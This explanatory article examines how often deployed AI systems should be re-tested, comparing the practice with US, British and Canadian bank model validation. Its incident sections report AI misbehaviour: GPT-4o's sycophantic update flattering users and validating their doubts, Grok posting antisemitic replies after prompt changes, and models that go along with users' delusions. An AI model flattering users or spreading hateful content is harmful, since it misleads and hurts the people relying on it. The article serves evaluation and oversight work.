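# How often deployed AI models should be re-evaluated, and what bank model validation can teach

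## What re-evaluating a deployed AI model means

Re-evaluating a deployed AI model means repeating some or all of its tests after people have started using it. Suppose a chatbot passes its safety tests in January. By June, its maker has rewritten its hidden instructions and adjusted its filters but kept the product name, and its users, who were at first office workers, now include teenagers looking for someone to talk to. The January results may still hold, but nobody can know that without testing again.

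One of OpenAI's ChatGPT models seems to have changed substantially between August and October 2025 while keeping the same name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared two rounds of a test in which a second AI model plays a user sliding into delusion or conspiracy. A grader counts harmful behaviours, such as flattery or treating the delusion as true, and helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. Harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by roughly ten to one in August, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed. The comparison used only 14 opening prompts, so the exact ratios are unreliable. But an older OpenAI model scored about the same in both rounds, so a change in the test itself is unlikely to explain the difference.

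The change was an improvement, but anyone still relying on the August result would have been wrong. It is hard to tell from outside what had changed, because the reply to a user's question depends on much more than the model.

### The parts of a deployed system

The deployed system is everything that shapes what a user receives. Its main parts are these:

- The model weights, the numbers that training produces and that turn an input into an output. Further training changes them. So does quantization, which stores the numbers at lower precision so that the model runs more cheaply.
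- The system prompt, a standing text of instructions that the model reads ahead of the user's message. It sets the product's role and tone and lists what the model should decline.
- Safety classifiers, separate programs that screen what goes in or comes out and can block it.
- Routing, which decides which of several models will answer. OpenAI's router, for instance, moves especially sensitive conversations to models that reason at more length.
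- Retrieval and tools. Retrieval fetches documents for the model to read, and tools let it search the web, run code or act in other software.
- Run settings, above all how much the model may reason before it answers.
- Serving software, which runs the model on the provider's machines, prepares inputs such as images and picks each word from the probabilities that the model computes.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) adds a last layer, the surface through which people reach the system. The same nominal model may be available through both a chat app and an API, the interface through which other software sends it requests. Researchers mostly test through the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate, but most users never use it. OpenAI's documentation presents certain API names as the models behind the ChatGPT app, so Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants paste whole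 conversations into the app by hand to see whether the two matched, and they did not. GPT-4o showed nearly twice the intensity of harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, and in the app it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller and the app was slightly worse, so testers evidently cannot treat API scores as a worst case.

Run settings can matter as much as the surface. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model on medical advice and varied how much of the advice was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training set was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave worse answers as the share of harmful advice rose. Kaplan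 induced the damage on purpose, in a model far smaller than the leading ones, so the size of the effect in other models is unknown. But businesses do shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, and a safety test in the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed the damage.

So a test result applies to a whole configuration, and the weights are one part of it. Regulation only partly reflects this. Abraham and Bucknall observe that current governance obligations apply mainly to the model, while many of the changes after release happen in the layers around it. For example, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for the makers of the most advanced models, covers models and excludes systems, yet its signatories accept that they should consider the software a model will foreseeably be built into.

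### Who controls which part

A provider makes a model and serves it. A deployer builds a product on top. OpenAI and Anthropic are providers; a hospital group that sets up a triage assistant on one of their models is a deployer. (EU law uses the words differently. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the AI Act, a company that builds a model into its own system is a "downstream provider", and "deployer" means whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, other than privately.)

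The provider controls the weights, the serving software and its own classifiers. The deployer writes the system prompt, chooses the tools and documents, sometimes trains the model further on its own data, and decides who gets access. Neither can test the whole system alone, because the provider does not know every product built on its model and the deployer cannot inspect what happens behind the API. Cloud companies that host other firms' models can also change the system. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure applies content filtering to OpenAI's models by default, and that OpenAI's own API does not have that filter. A deployer who moves from one to the other has therefore changed the system without choosing a new model.

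The deployer chooses a model name, which can be either a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is the name of one fixed version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, while an alias is a name that the provider can point at new versions. For example, OpenAI's chat-latest is an alias for the newest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists updates to the model it points to in June, August and October of that year. OpenAI advises customers to build their products on its named models rather than on chat-latest.

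A model's name does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, because the company changed its naming scheme between the two. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine providers they checked offer dated or versioned names, but only two publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently stands for. None of the seven that also run a chatbot disclose which snapshot the chatbot uses, so the model name shown in a chat app works like an alias.

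A deployer who uses a snapshot removes the largest source of change but keeps several smaller ones. Anthropic promises not to change a snapshot's weights. It makes no such promise about the request router, the safety classifiers or the software that picks each word, and it warns that updates to these occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI made this type of change in February 2026, when it used its serving software to speed up GPT-5.2 by about 40% without changing the weights.

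### Three sources of change

The most obvious reason to re-evaluate a deployed model is that someone has changed the system. Usually this is the provider, but sometimes it is the deployer. Providers sometimes make a change without publicly tying it to a version and a date, which is called a silent update. A change to the system may cause behavioural drift, a change over time in how the system responds to the same inputs. This kind of drift is the easiest to look for, at least in principle, because the tester can ask the same questions again and compare the answers.

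The users and uses of a system can also change while the system itself stays the same, which is called usage drift. A writing assistant that a company tested on office memos may end up giving medical advice, or a product for adults may catch on among children. Repeating the old test won't detect this, because the system will give the same answers and get the same scores, even though people now use it differently. Testers need new questions drawn from current use. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, written for the US banks it supervises, describes the same danger in financial models, warning that even a sound model can be risky outside the environment it was designed for. A bank can get into that position deliberately, by applying an old model to a new product, or accidentally, as its customers change their behaviour.

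Outsiders can also learn something new while the system and its users stay the same. They may publish a new way to talk a model past its safeguards, or build a better test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* shows how much a better test can matter. The company's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce published research. A researcher examined the failures and found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After the team fixed these faults and ran the model in a less restrictive software harness, it scored 95%.

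This grading error understated a useful skill. The same error in a test of a dangerous skill would be more serious, because a developer could have released a model based on a low score that came from the grader. Retesting for this reason means applying the new method to old models, including those their providers have not changed since release. The FDIC similarly notes that new evidence or theoretical research may call for modifying or even replacing the original methods of a bank's model.

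### Full evaluation, regression test and monitoring

Re-evaluating a deployed model can take anywhere from an afternoon to several months, and much of the disagreement about how often to do it comes from people having different kinds of test in mind.

A full evaluation examines what the system can do, how it can fail and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission's code describes four steps: identify the risks, analyse each one, decide whether they are acceptable, and if not, add safeguards and repeat the process. Signatories do this at least before a model goes on the market. A full evaluation is the only one of these methods designed to find abilities and failures nobody had listed beforehand, but it takes a lot of work. Anthropic's published report on its model Opus 4.7 runs to more than two hundred pages. Even a narrow study is laborious when people do the grading. Kirgis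 and colleagues covered two models and eight behaviours, and a team of research assistants had to produce 2,240 gradings, two for each of 1,120 replies.

A regression test reruns a fixed set of questions to check whether the system still handles what it used to handle. Anthropic says a healthy system should pass nearly all of them, so a drop in the score is a sign that something is broken. It suggests that a team can start with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures. *Continuous evals in CI*, Anthropic's guide for deployers, describes running the tests automatically on a schedule and after any change to the agent's configuration, and adding a new test for every incident in live use.

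These checks are quick enough to run often. Zhu and Arasanipalai (2026), in *Evals for subjective, stateful agents*, describe a system at Descript, a maker of video-editing software, that replays real user projects each time the model changes and measures quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours. Fixed questions can also reveal large shifts. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measures how often models try to persuade people on harmful topics, using nearly the same set of topics for three successive versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In some of the worst categories, including physical violence, the newest version attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones.

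A regression test covers only what somebody thought to include, so a system can pass every question and still have acquired a dangerous skill that none of them tests. A provider that knows the questions may also, deliberately or not, tune its system to them while its behaviour elsewhere drifts. Abraham and Bucknall concede that this problem would affect their own proposals for retesting.

Ongoing monitoring tracks the system in live use. OpenAI, for example, runs automated checks on its GPT-6 Astra model's work as an agent, and these can raise a safety alert or stop a conversation for review. Once set up, monitoring covers far more conversations than any test could. It is also the only method here that directly observes who is using the system and for what, so it is the natural way to notice usage drift. Anthropic lists its drawbacks: problems reach users before anyone knows about them, the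 signals are noisy, and live conversations have no reference answers to check against. A monitor can therefore flag an odd reply more easily than it can judge a plausible one.

The Commission's code combines all of these. Signatories run lighter evaluations at set trigger points and monitor the model after release, and what they find can lead them to broaden the assessment or repeat the full process. They don't have to redo parts of an earlier assessment that still apply. This seems a sensible way to limit the use of an expensive procedure, but it relies heavily on the lighter checks. Kaplan's damaged model, for example, would have passed a regression test in its default setting, and no full evaluation would have followed.

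### Why compare AI companies with banks

Banks have long dealt with a version of this problem. They use many models to approve loans, value assets and decide how much capital to hold, and those models become outdated as markets and customers change. Banks call checking a model "validation" and repeating the check "revalidation". US regulators have published guidance on bank models for decades. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists a document on credit-scoring models from 1997. The guidance that followed in 2011 asked banks to review every model at least once a year, whether or not anything had happened, and to validate material changes when they made them. Discussions of AI often treat these two kinds of check as one.

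The comparison with banking has limits. In April 2026 regulators replaced the 2011 guidance, as OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced, and the new version excludes generative AI as too new and fast-moving, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. Banking therefore offers no existing rule for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. But banks have long experience with the choices that providers and deployers of these models now face: how often to re-evaluate a system when nothing is known to have changed, which events should trigger a re-evaluation before the scheduled date, and who should carry it out.

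## How banks decide when to recheck a model

For fifteen years, guidance known as SR 11-7 set the timetable for model checks at US banks. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011. The OCC had published a bulletin on model validation in 2000, and the 2011 guidance also covered how banks build, use and govern models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017 with what the OCC describes as technical changes.

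The FDIC defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into a quantitative estimate. Credit scoring is a standard example. A bank's model for car loans might use an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the chance of default within two years.

### One model under the 2011 guidance

The bank first enters the model in its inventory, a firm-wide list of models in use, in development or recently retired. The entry gives the model's purpose, its inputs, any limits on its use, the people responsible for it and the date of its last update. It also gives the dates of past and planned validations and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid. If the bank later makes a variant for motorcycle loans that differs enough to need its own validation, the variant gets its own entry.

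The bank then decides how closely to examine the model based on its materiality, meaning how much depends on the model. The 2011 guidance called for more rigor where a model strongly affects business decisions or where its failure would do serious financial harm, but it left the rating scale to banks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced it, defines materiality more exactly, as a combination of exposure, which a bank can measure by the size of the portfolio, and purpose, which it has to judge. A model used to decide on $2 billion of car loans would rate high. The same model would probably rate low if the bank used it only to choose who receives an advertising letter. Complexity counts separately, as part of a model's inherent risk, so a simple formula can still be highly material.

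A bank validates a model before using it to make loans. The testers are people who neither built the model nor will use it, and they test more rigorously when the risk is higher. If they find significant faults, the bank should keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight limits, until the faults are fixed. If a product is so new that the data for a proper test do not exist, the bank may still use the model, but it has to record the gap, tell senior managers and compensate with other controls, such as a cap on the size of each loan.

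Monitoring begins once the model is scoring real applicants. The 2011 guidance left the frequency to banks, which were to consider the nature of the model, how often new data arrive and how much is at risk.

The bank also reviews the model at least once a year. The guidance required reviewers to determine whether the model was working as intended and whether the existing checks were sufficient. They could call for more validation work or suggest changes to earlier work, but they could also simply affirm the earlier work. If the economy, the applicants and the code had stayed much the same, the review might fill only a page or two.

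When developers make a material change to a model, the bank should validate the revised version before using it, however recently it completed the annual review. For example, the developers might add rent payments as an input in the second year. A useful test is to run the old and new versions side by side and compare their forecasts with what borrowers did. If the new version is no more accurate, the developers probably have more work to do before it replaces the old one.

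The guidance also called it "generally good practice" to fully revalidate every model "at some fixed interval", and left each bank to set the interval in its own policy. A bank that reviewed its car-loan model every year and fully validated it every three years would have been following the guidance.

All of this still applied if the bank bought the model from a vendor. It was supposed to obtain the vendor's test results, validate its own use of the product and keep comparing the scores with its own borrowers' behaviour. Vendors often keep their code secret, so the bank might have to learn about the model mostly by varying the inputs and watching the output. It also needed a plan in case the vendor withdrew the product.

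### What a full validation examines

A full validation covers conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

To assess conceptual soundness, validators check whether the model's design makes sense. They read the developers' records, question the choice of variables and check that the data represent the people the bank lends to. They also change the inputs slightly to see how much the output moves. If an extra $50 of monthly income moves an applicant's estimated chance of default from 3% to 12%, the model is probably unstable. Changing several inputs together can expose unintended interactions, and extreme values show where the model stops working. Validators repeat these checks whenever the model changes materially.

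Ongoing monitoring starts with routine checks of whether the data feeds are still accurate, whether only approved staff can alter the code, and whether the system logs every change. The bank also compares the model's output with a benchmark, such as a vendor's score for the same applicants. A large gap calls for an investigation, but it does not prove that the model is wrong, since the benchmark is only another prediction. The FDIC warns that close agreement can be misleading too. Two models built on data from the same prosperous decade may produce similar predictions and both miss the next recession.

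Monitoring should also cover overrides, where staff ignore or reverse the model's output. For example, a loan officer might know that an applicant's past default followed a hospital stay, and approve the loan even though the model scored the applicant as too risky. Each override is a sign that the model has a limitation. If overrides are frequent or consistently improve results, the model probably needs rebuilding. In lending, it is hard to judge whether overrides improve results, because the bank sees repayment only on the loans it makes. If an officer refuses someone the model would have approved, the bank can't find out whether that person would have repaid.

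Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what later happened. Back-testing, its best-known form, makes this comparison for a period whose data were not used to build the model. If a bank makes 10,000 car loans, each with an estimated 3% chance of default, it should expect about 300 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 17, so the total should fall between roughly 267 and 333 in 95% of cases. The bank would need to explain a count of 360, which could mean that the model lacks an important variable or combines its variables wrongly, or that the bank was very unlucky. In practice, defaults are not independent, because a factory closure or a recession affects many borrowers at once. The true range is wider, and the bank has to judge by how much.

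A model can predict the total number of defaults correctly and still fail to separate safe borrowers from risky ones. If it predicts 300 defaults across loans with varied scores and exactly 300 occur, but borrowers it rated safe default as often as those it rated risky, it is useless for deciding whom to lend to. The guidance therefore recommended several tests, including some that check whether a model ranks borrowers in the right order.

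Back-testing is also slow. The car-loan model forecasts defaults over two years, so no loan will have a complete result at the first annual review. The FDIC recommends early-warning measures for this period, and a lender might count missed first payments. These measures supplement the later back-test but do not replace it. Annual reviews of a model with a long forecast horizon therefore depend heavily on monitoring, at least at first.

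### How US regulators gave up fixed dates

The 2011 guidance covered the yearly review and the full validation at some fixed interval in the same paragraph, and some banks treated them as one requirement. In an October 2025 bulletin, the OCC reported that people had sometimes taken "fixed interval" to mean a year, and so thought the guidance required a full validation annually. Even small banks with simple models did this. Some also set up their own modelling teams in case a vendor's model failed, without asking whether their risks justified the expense.

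The OCC addressed the bulletin to community banks, which it defines as those with up to $30 billion in assets. It told them they did not have to fully validate their models every year, and promised not to criticise a bank solely for the frequency or scope of its validation if the bank had chosen them reasonably. The OCC also promised to repeat this message to its examiners, which suggests that some of them had shared the misreading. The bulletin did not withdraw the lighter annual review.

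The three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. Under the new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2, the timing of validation depends on a model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, and practical constraints such as limited data. The OCC also withdrew its model risk handbook and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring that day.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
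|---|---|---|
| Before first use | Validate; if data are lacking, record the gap and add controls | Generally validate, with room for exceptions such as an urgent business need |
| Routine review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Full validation | Good practice at some fixed interval | No set interval |
| Material change | Validate before putting the change into use | Frequency and scope of changes help to determine timing |
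| Immaterial models | Simpler approach possible, but still a yearly review | Identifying and monitoring them may be enough |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Excluded |

The change to the fourth row has attracted less notice than the loss of the annual review, but it may matter as much. Banks used to be told separately to validate material changes, whereas now the amount of change is one of several considerations. Most banks would presumably still validate a rebuilt credit model before using it, but that now depends more on their own policies.

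The new guidance is also weaker. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. Under a footnote, supervisors can still act when poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner therefore could not object only because a bank had not reviewed its car-loan model for four years. The examiner would have to show that the neglect led to such a violation or practice.

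### The arguments over fixed dates

The regulators argue against a fixed interval because models and banks differ. A fixed interval puts a simple model that rarely changes on the same routine as a complicated one that developers revise every month. Validators are expensive, and rechecking the simple model leaves them less time for the complicated one. The OCC (2026) presented the new guidance as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and make examinations follow risk. Banks welcomed it, and the president of the American Bankers Association thanked the agencies for "necessary, practical and actionable updates" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

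This is a good argument against validating every model in full every year, but the 2011 guidance did not call for that. The argument is much weaker against a short yearly review that may end by affirming earlier work. The examples of waste the OCC gave in 2025 were full annual validations and unneeded modelling teams. Neither its bulletin nor the 2026 guidance estimates what the lighter reviews cost or gives an example of one that did harm.

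The 2011 guidance contains some of the best reasons for rechecking models on a fixed schedule. The FDIC's text describes validation as an important check in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic. In a long boom, for example, the car-loan model passes its back-tests because few borrowers default, and since nobody touches the code, no change triggers a new validation. Meanwhile, the bank has gradually loosened its lending standards, and the model was never built for the people who now apply. A bank that waits for a triggering event may not recheck the model until the losses arrive, whereas a scheduled review gives it a chance to notice earlier that the applicants are different.

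Event-driven checks also need someone to report the event. According to the FDIC's text, users are less likely to question a model when its results favour them. A lending department whose bonuses depend on loan volume has little reason to complain about a model that approves too many people. Due dates are easy to audit, and the 2011 guidance made internal auditors responsible for checking whether validations happened on time. Without due dates, a bank can nearly always say that nothing had happened to justify a validation.

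Reviews on fixed dates can become a formality if they are allowed to simply affirm earlier work. A team with 200 models and a December deadline can affirm most of them without much thought. That is a reason to check the quality of the reviews, but it doesn't show that the team would have looked harder without a deadline. It is more sensible to do light reviews on a fixed schedule and intensive validations in response to risk and change, which is close to the 2011 guidance, which people later misread.

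### What banks actually do

Some banks had moved away from fixed validation schedules before regulators did. ProSight's *The Model Risk Questions Senior Leaders Should Be Asking* reports that, in an industry survey from before the April 2026 guidance, nearly one in three institutions validated their lowest-risk models only when something changed. The rest apparently still used scheduled dates even for these models. ProSight gives no sample size, typical interval or count of overdue validations, so the survey is better evidence of the general direction of practice than of its details.

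Respondents at banks of all sizes also said that they had too few staff to run model risk management as they would like. The shortage is a reason not to use validators on models that hardly matter. It is also a reason to set deadlines, because a short-staffed team without them may keep putting off the work. ProSight itself cautions that a more targeted approach does not automatically reduce the workload.

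A rule to revalidate models after they change can be hard to follow when a bank cannot see inside a vendor's model, because the bank may not know when it has changed. In the survey, 88% of institutions outsourced some of the work of building or running models. Only 2% of respondents said that vendors explain the hidden parts of their products very well or extremely well. Even so, 96% had not ended any vendor relationship over such deficiencies in three years.

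There seems to be no published study of how often revalidation finds a serious fault, or of whether scheduled checks find more than event-driven ones. Regulators cited supervisory and industry experience to justify both the 2011 guidance and its replacement, but gave no figures. Banks probably have the data, because under the 2011 guidance they were expected to document the problems that validators found and how they resolved them. A few large banks could settle much of the argument by comparing the faults found in routine reviews with those found after a change. Until they do, the long use of annual reviews is only weak evidence that the reviews work, although it is evidence that banks can carry them out.

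### Generative AI in the US, Britain and Canada

The 2026 guidance still covers traditional statistical models and some AI, but it excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions. Rapid change is a slightly odd reason for the exclusion, because the guidance treats the frequency of changes as a factor in when to validate, and rapid change would normally be a reason to check more often. The agencies may have doubted that anything they wrote would stay accurate for long. Stanley (2026) reads the exclusion this way in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, and argues that banks still have to face the risks.

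The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the excluded tools are still subject to the general risk management expectations that apply to everything a bank does. By June 2026, examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

In April the agencies also promised to issue a public request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The OCC repeated the promise in a report covered in Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The request was still only planned on 9 July, when the consulting firm CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and it does not seem to have appeared since.

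OCC examiners have had a guide to AI since 4 November, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), whose title is the US administration's current name for AI in general. It suggests grading each use of AI by what could go wrong, how far the system acts on its own and how closely people oversee it, rather than by technical sophistication. This adds autonomy to the old idea of materiality. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

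The framework addresses models that keep changing after release more directly than the April guidance does. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, banks may adjust how often they check a system based on the possible consequences, the rate of change, how likely the system is to give different answers to the same question, and how much they rely on outside or continuously updated models. A bank may also reassess each use after a material change, and may monitor for rare failures that could cause serious harm as well as for average performance. Almost every suggestion is worded with "may" or "could". The framework creates no obligations for banks, and the OCC expects to revise it regularly.

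Regulators in Britain and Canada still require recurring checks but don't set one interval for every model. In 2023, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published its statement SS1/23 for banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA asks these banks to revalidate each model periodically, at a frequency that fits the model's tier. Revalidation is typically less detailed than the first validation and, much like the old American review, is meant to find out whether earlier findings still hold or need more work. Material changes to a model also require validation. The same principles apply to AI models.

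Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions went further than American regulators by explicitly counting AI and machine-learning methods as models. Its guideline E-23, completed in September 2025 and taking effect in May 2027, applies to insurers as well as banks. It ties the frequency and depth of review to each model's risk rating, with further review when a model changes. Each institution must work out how often a particular system needs checking.

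## How a model changes under an unchanged name

A bank that buys a model from a vendor may not find out when the vendor changes it. Customers of AI companies have the same problem, but with more parts that can change while the model's name stays the same. How much of the original evaluation still applies depends on which part changed.

| What changes | Who can see the change | Does the release evaluation still apply? |
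|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider; customers only if the name changes too | No, except as a baseline |
| Compression of the weights | The provider or host; few hosts publish the precision | Probably, but only a retest can confirm it |
| System prompt | Whoever wrote it, and the public if they publish it | Often for skills; not for tone, opinions or refusals |
| Safety classifiers | The provider or host | For the bare model, but not for what reaches users |
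| Routing | The provider | Only for requests that reach the tested model |
| Tools and retrieval | Whoever connects them; nobody sees every change in a live source such as the web | Not for tasks that use the new tool or source |
| Serving software | The provider or host | Only if the new software works properly |
| The version behind an alias | The provider; customers if it publishes the switch | For the old version only |

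In almost every row, the provider can see the change but its customers cannot. Most of what outsiders know about such changes therefore comes from accounts that companies published after something went wrong. These accounts are detailed but skewed as a sample, because they rarely cover changes that caused no complaints and never cover faults that nobody noticed.

### New weights and compressed weights

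OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and then kept retraining it under the same name. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

The update that reached all users on 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI attributed this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

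The tests before launch had generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That was a poor check for sycophancy, because users' approval was part of the cause. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

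By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the bad version for about five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Rerunning the release evaluation would not have caught the fault, because it contained no test for it.

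Compression by quantization is harder to notice than retraining, because the answers may be almost identical or only slightly worse. Abraham and Bucknall found that only one of seven hosts, Together AI, publishes the precision it uses for each model. Together serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a compact format called MXFP4, while Groq serves the same model at a precision it does not disclose. A customer who switches between them cannot tell whether the compression has changed or whether an earlier test still applies.

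### System prompts

A new system prompt can change a model's behaviour quickly without a full update, as Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025). He was discussing Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X. Grok's prompt caused two public failures in 2025.

In the first incident, somebody changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to an xAI statement in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). For several hours, Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed the behaviour, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for a similar incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

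The person who made the May change had got around xAI's review process. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI promised in response to make its reviews stricter, have a team watch for bad answers around the clock, and publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Grok failed again less than two months later, when an update to the code around it brought some old instructions back into use at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Grok then posted antisemitic and pro-Nazi replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the next morning, but the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

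To find the cause, xAI's engineers tested different versions of the prompt. They blamed lines telling Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering, to keep its replies human and engaging, and not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The first two sound harmless, and a reviewer who only read them might well have approved them. Running the prompt on a few hateful posts would probably have revealed the problem.

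Outsiders couldn't have relied on the published prompts either. xAI was updating its prompts on GitHub by hand, and the programmer Simon Willison noticed that the line about political correctness did not appear anywhere in their history.

A provider can also use prompts to shift a model's views on purpose. The New York Times tested Grok under successive prompts and found that by 11 July the edits had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. The Decoder reported that its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A test of Grok's political bias from that spring would have been out of date by summer, though a test of its mathematics might still have been accurate.

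### Filters and tools

Safety classifiers often change because someone has found a new way past them. Ordinary users notice when a provider tightens a classifier, because requests that used to work stop working, but hardly anyone except people trying to misuse the model notices when a provider loosens one. After either change, tests of the bare model remain valid, but tests of how often the whole product blocks dangerous requests need repeating.

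Tools can change a system's answers even if the provider does nothing. xAI's next model, Grok 4, could search the web. When someone asked for its surname, it had none, so it searched and sometimes found the viral meme from the July failure, in which an earlier Grok model had called itself "MechaHitler". When asked for its opinion on a topic, Grok 4 sometimes looked up what Musk had written about it. xAI fixed both problems by editing the prompt again, according to a company statement that Willison reproduced.

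No test before 8 July could have found the first problem, because the meme did not exist yet. A changelog would not have shown it either, since the change happened on the web. A release evaluation of a model with search tests it against the web as it was that day, and how quickly the results go out of date depends on the subject.

### Routing and serving software

Three faults in Anthropic's serving system overlapped in August and September 2025, and none involved a change to the model weights. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the first to 5 August, when a router began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests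 went to the wrong servers.

The misrouting affected users very unevenly. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's cloud and at less than 0.0004% on Google's. The router tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server, so one person could have a bad session while a colleague saw nothing unusual. A tester who used Google's cloud would almost certainly have concluded that the model was fine.

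The second fault began on 25 August, when a wrong setting on some servers occasionally caused Thai or Chinese characters to appear in English replies. The third came from new code for choosing each word, which exposed an old bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The bug sometimes made the software discard the most probable word. Engineers had worked around a related problem in December 2024, but they removed the workaround on 26 August because they believed they had fixed the cause. After that, the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

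Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the first fault began. Its benchmarks and safety tests had missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not reported. In its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic said that detailed user reports helped it isolate the bugs.

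Anthropic responded by making its tests more sensitive and running them continuously on the systems that serve real users. Mike Hearn, whose comment appears in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one piece of code by itself. A unit test could reveal that a program discards the most likely word much more directly than a drop in a benchmark score could.

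Deployers have even less information. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 programming prompts three to five times each on several Claude models. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the infrastructure, but one failure could easily be chance, since the model also varied between runs on the same prompt. They acknowledge that a deployer usually cannot tell whether the cause is new weights, a new safety policy, different serving software or randomness.

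### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic had a comparable problem, this time in the product around the model. Users had been complaining since early March that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three separate changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. It went back to the old default on 7 April, after 34 days.
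- On 26 March it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April, after 15 days.
- On 16 April it told the model, in the system prompt, to keep its final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Coding quality fell, and the company removed the line four days later.

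Each change had passed some form of testing. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was only slightly less capable and much faster for most tasks. The company told users about the new default in the program, so this was not a silent update, but most people did not change the setting. Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as did several layers of software tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce. When Anthropic later had its own models review the faulty code with all the relevant files, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

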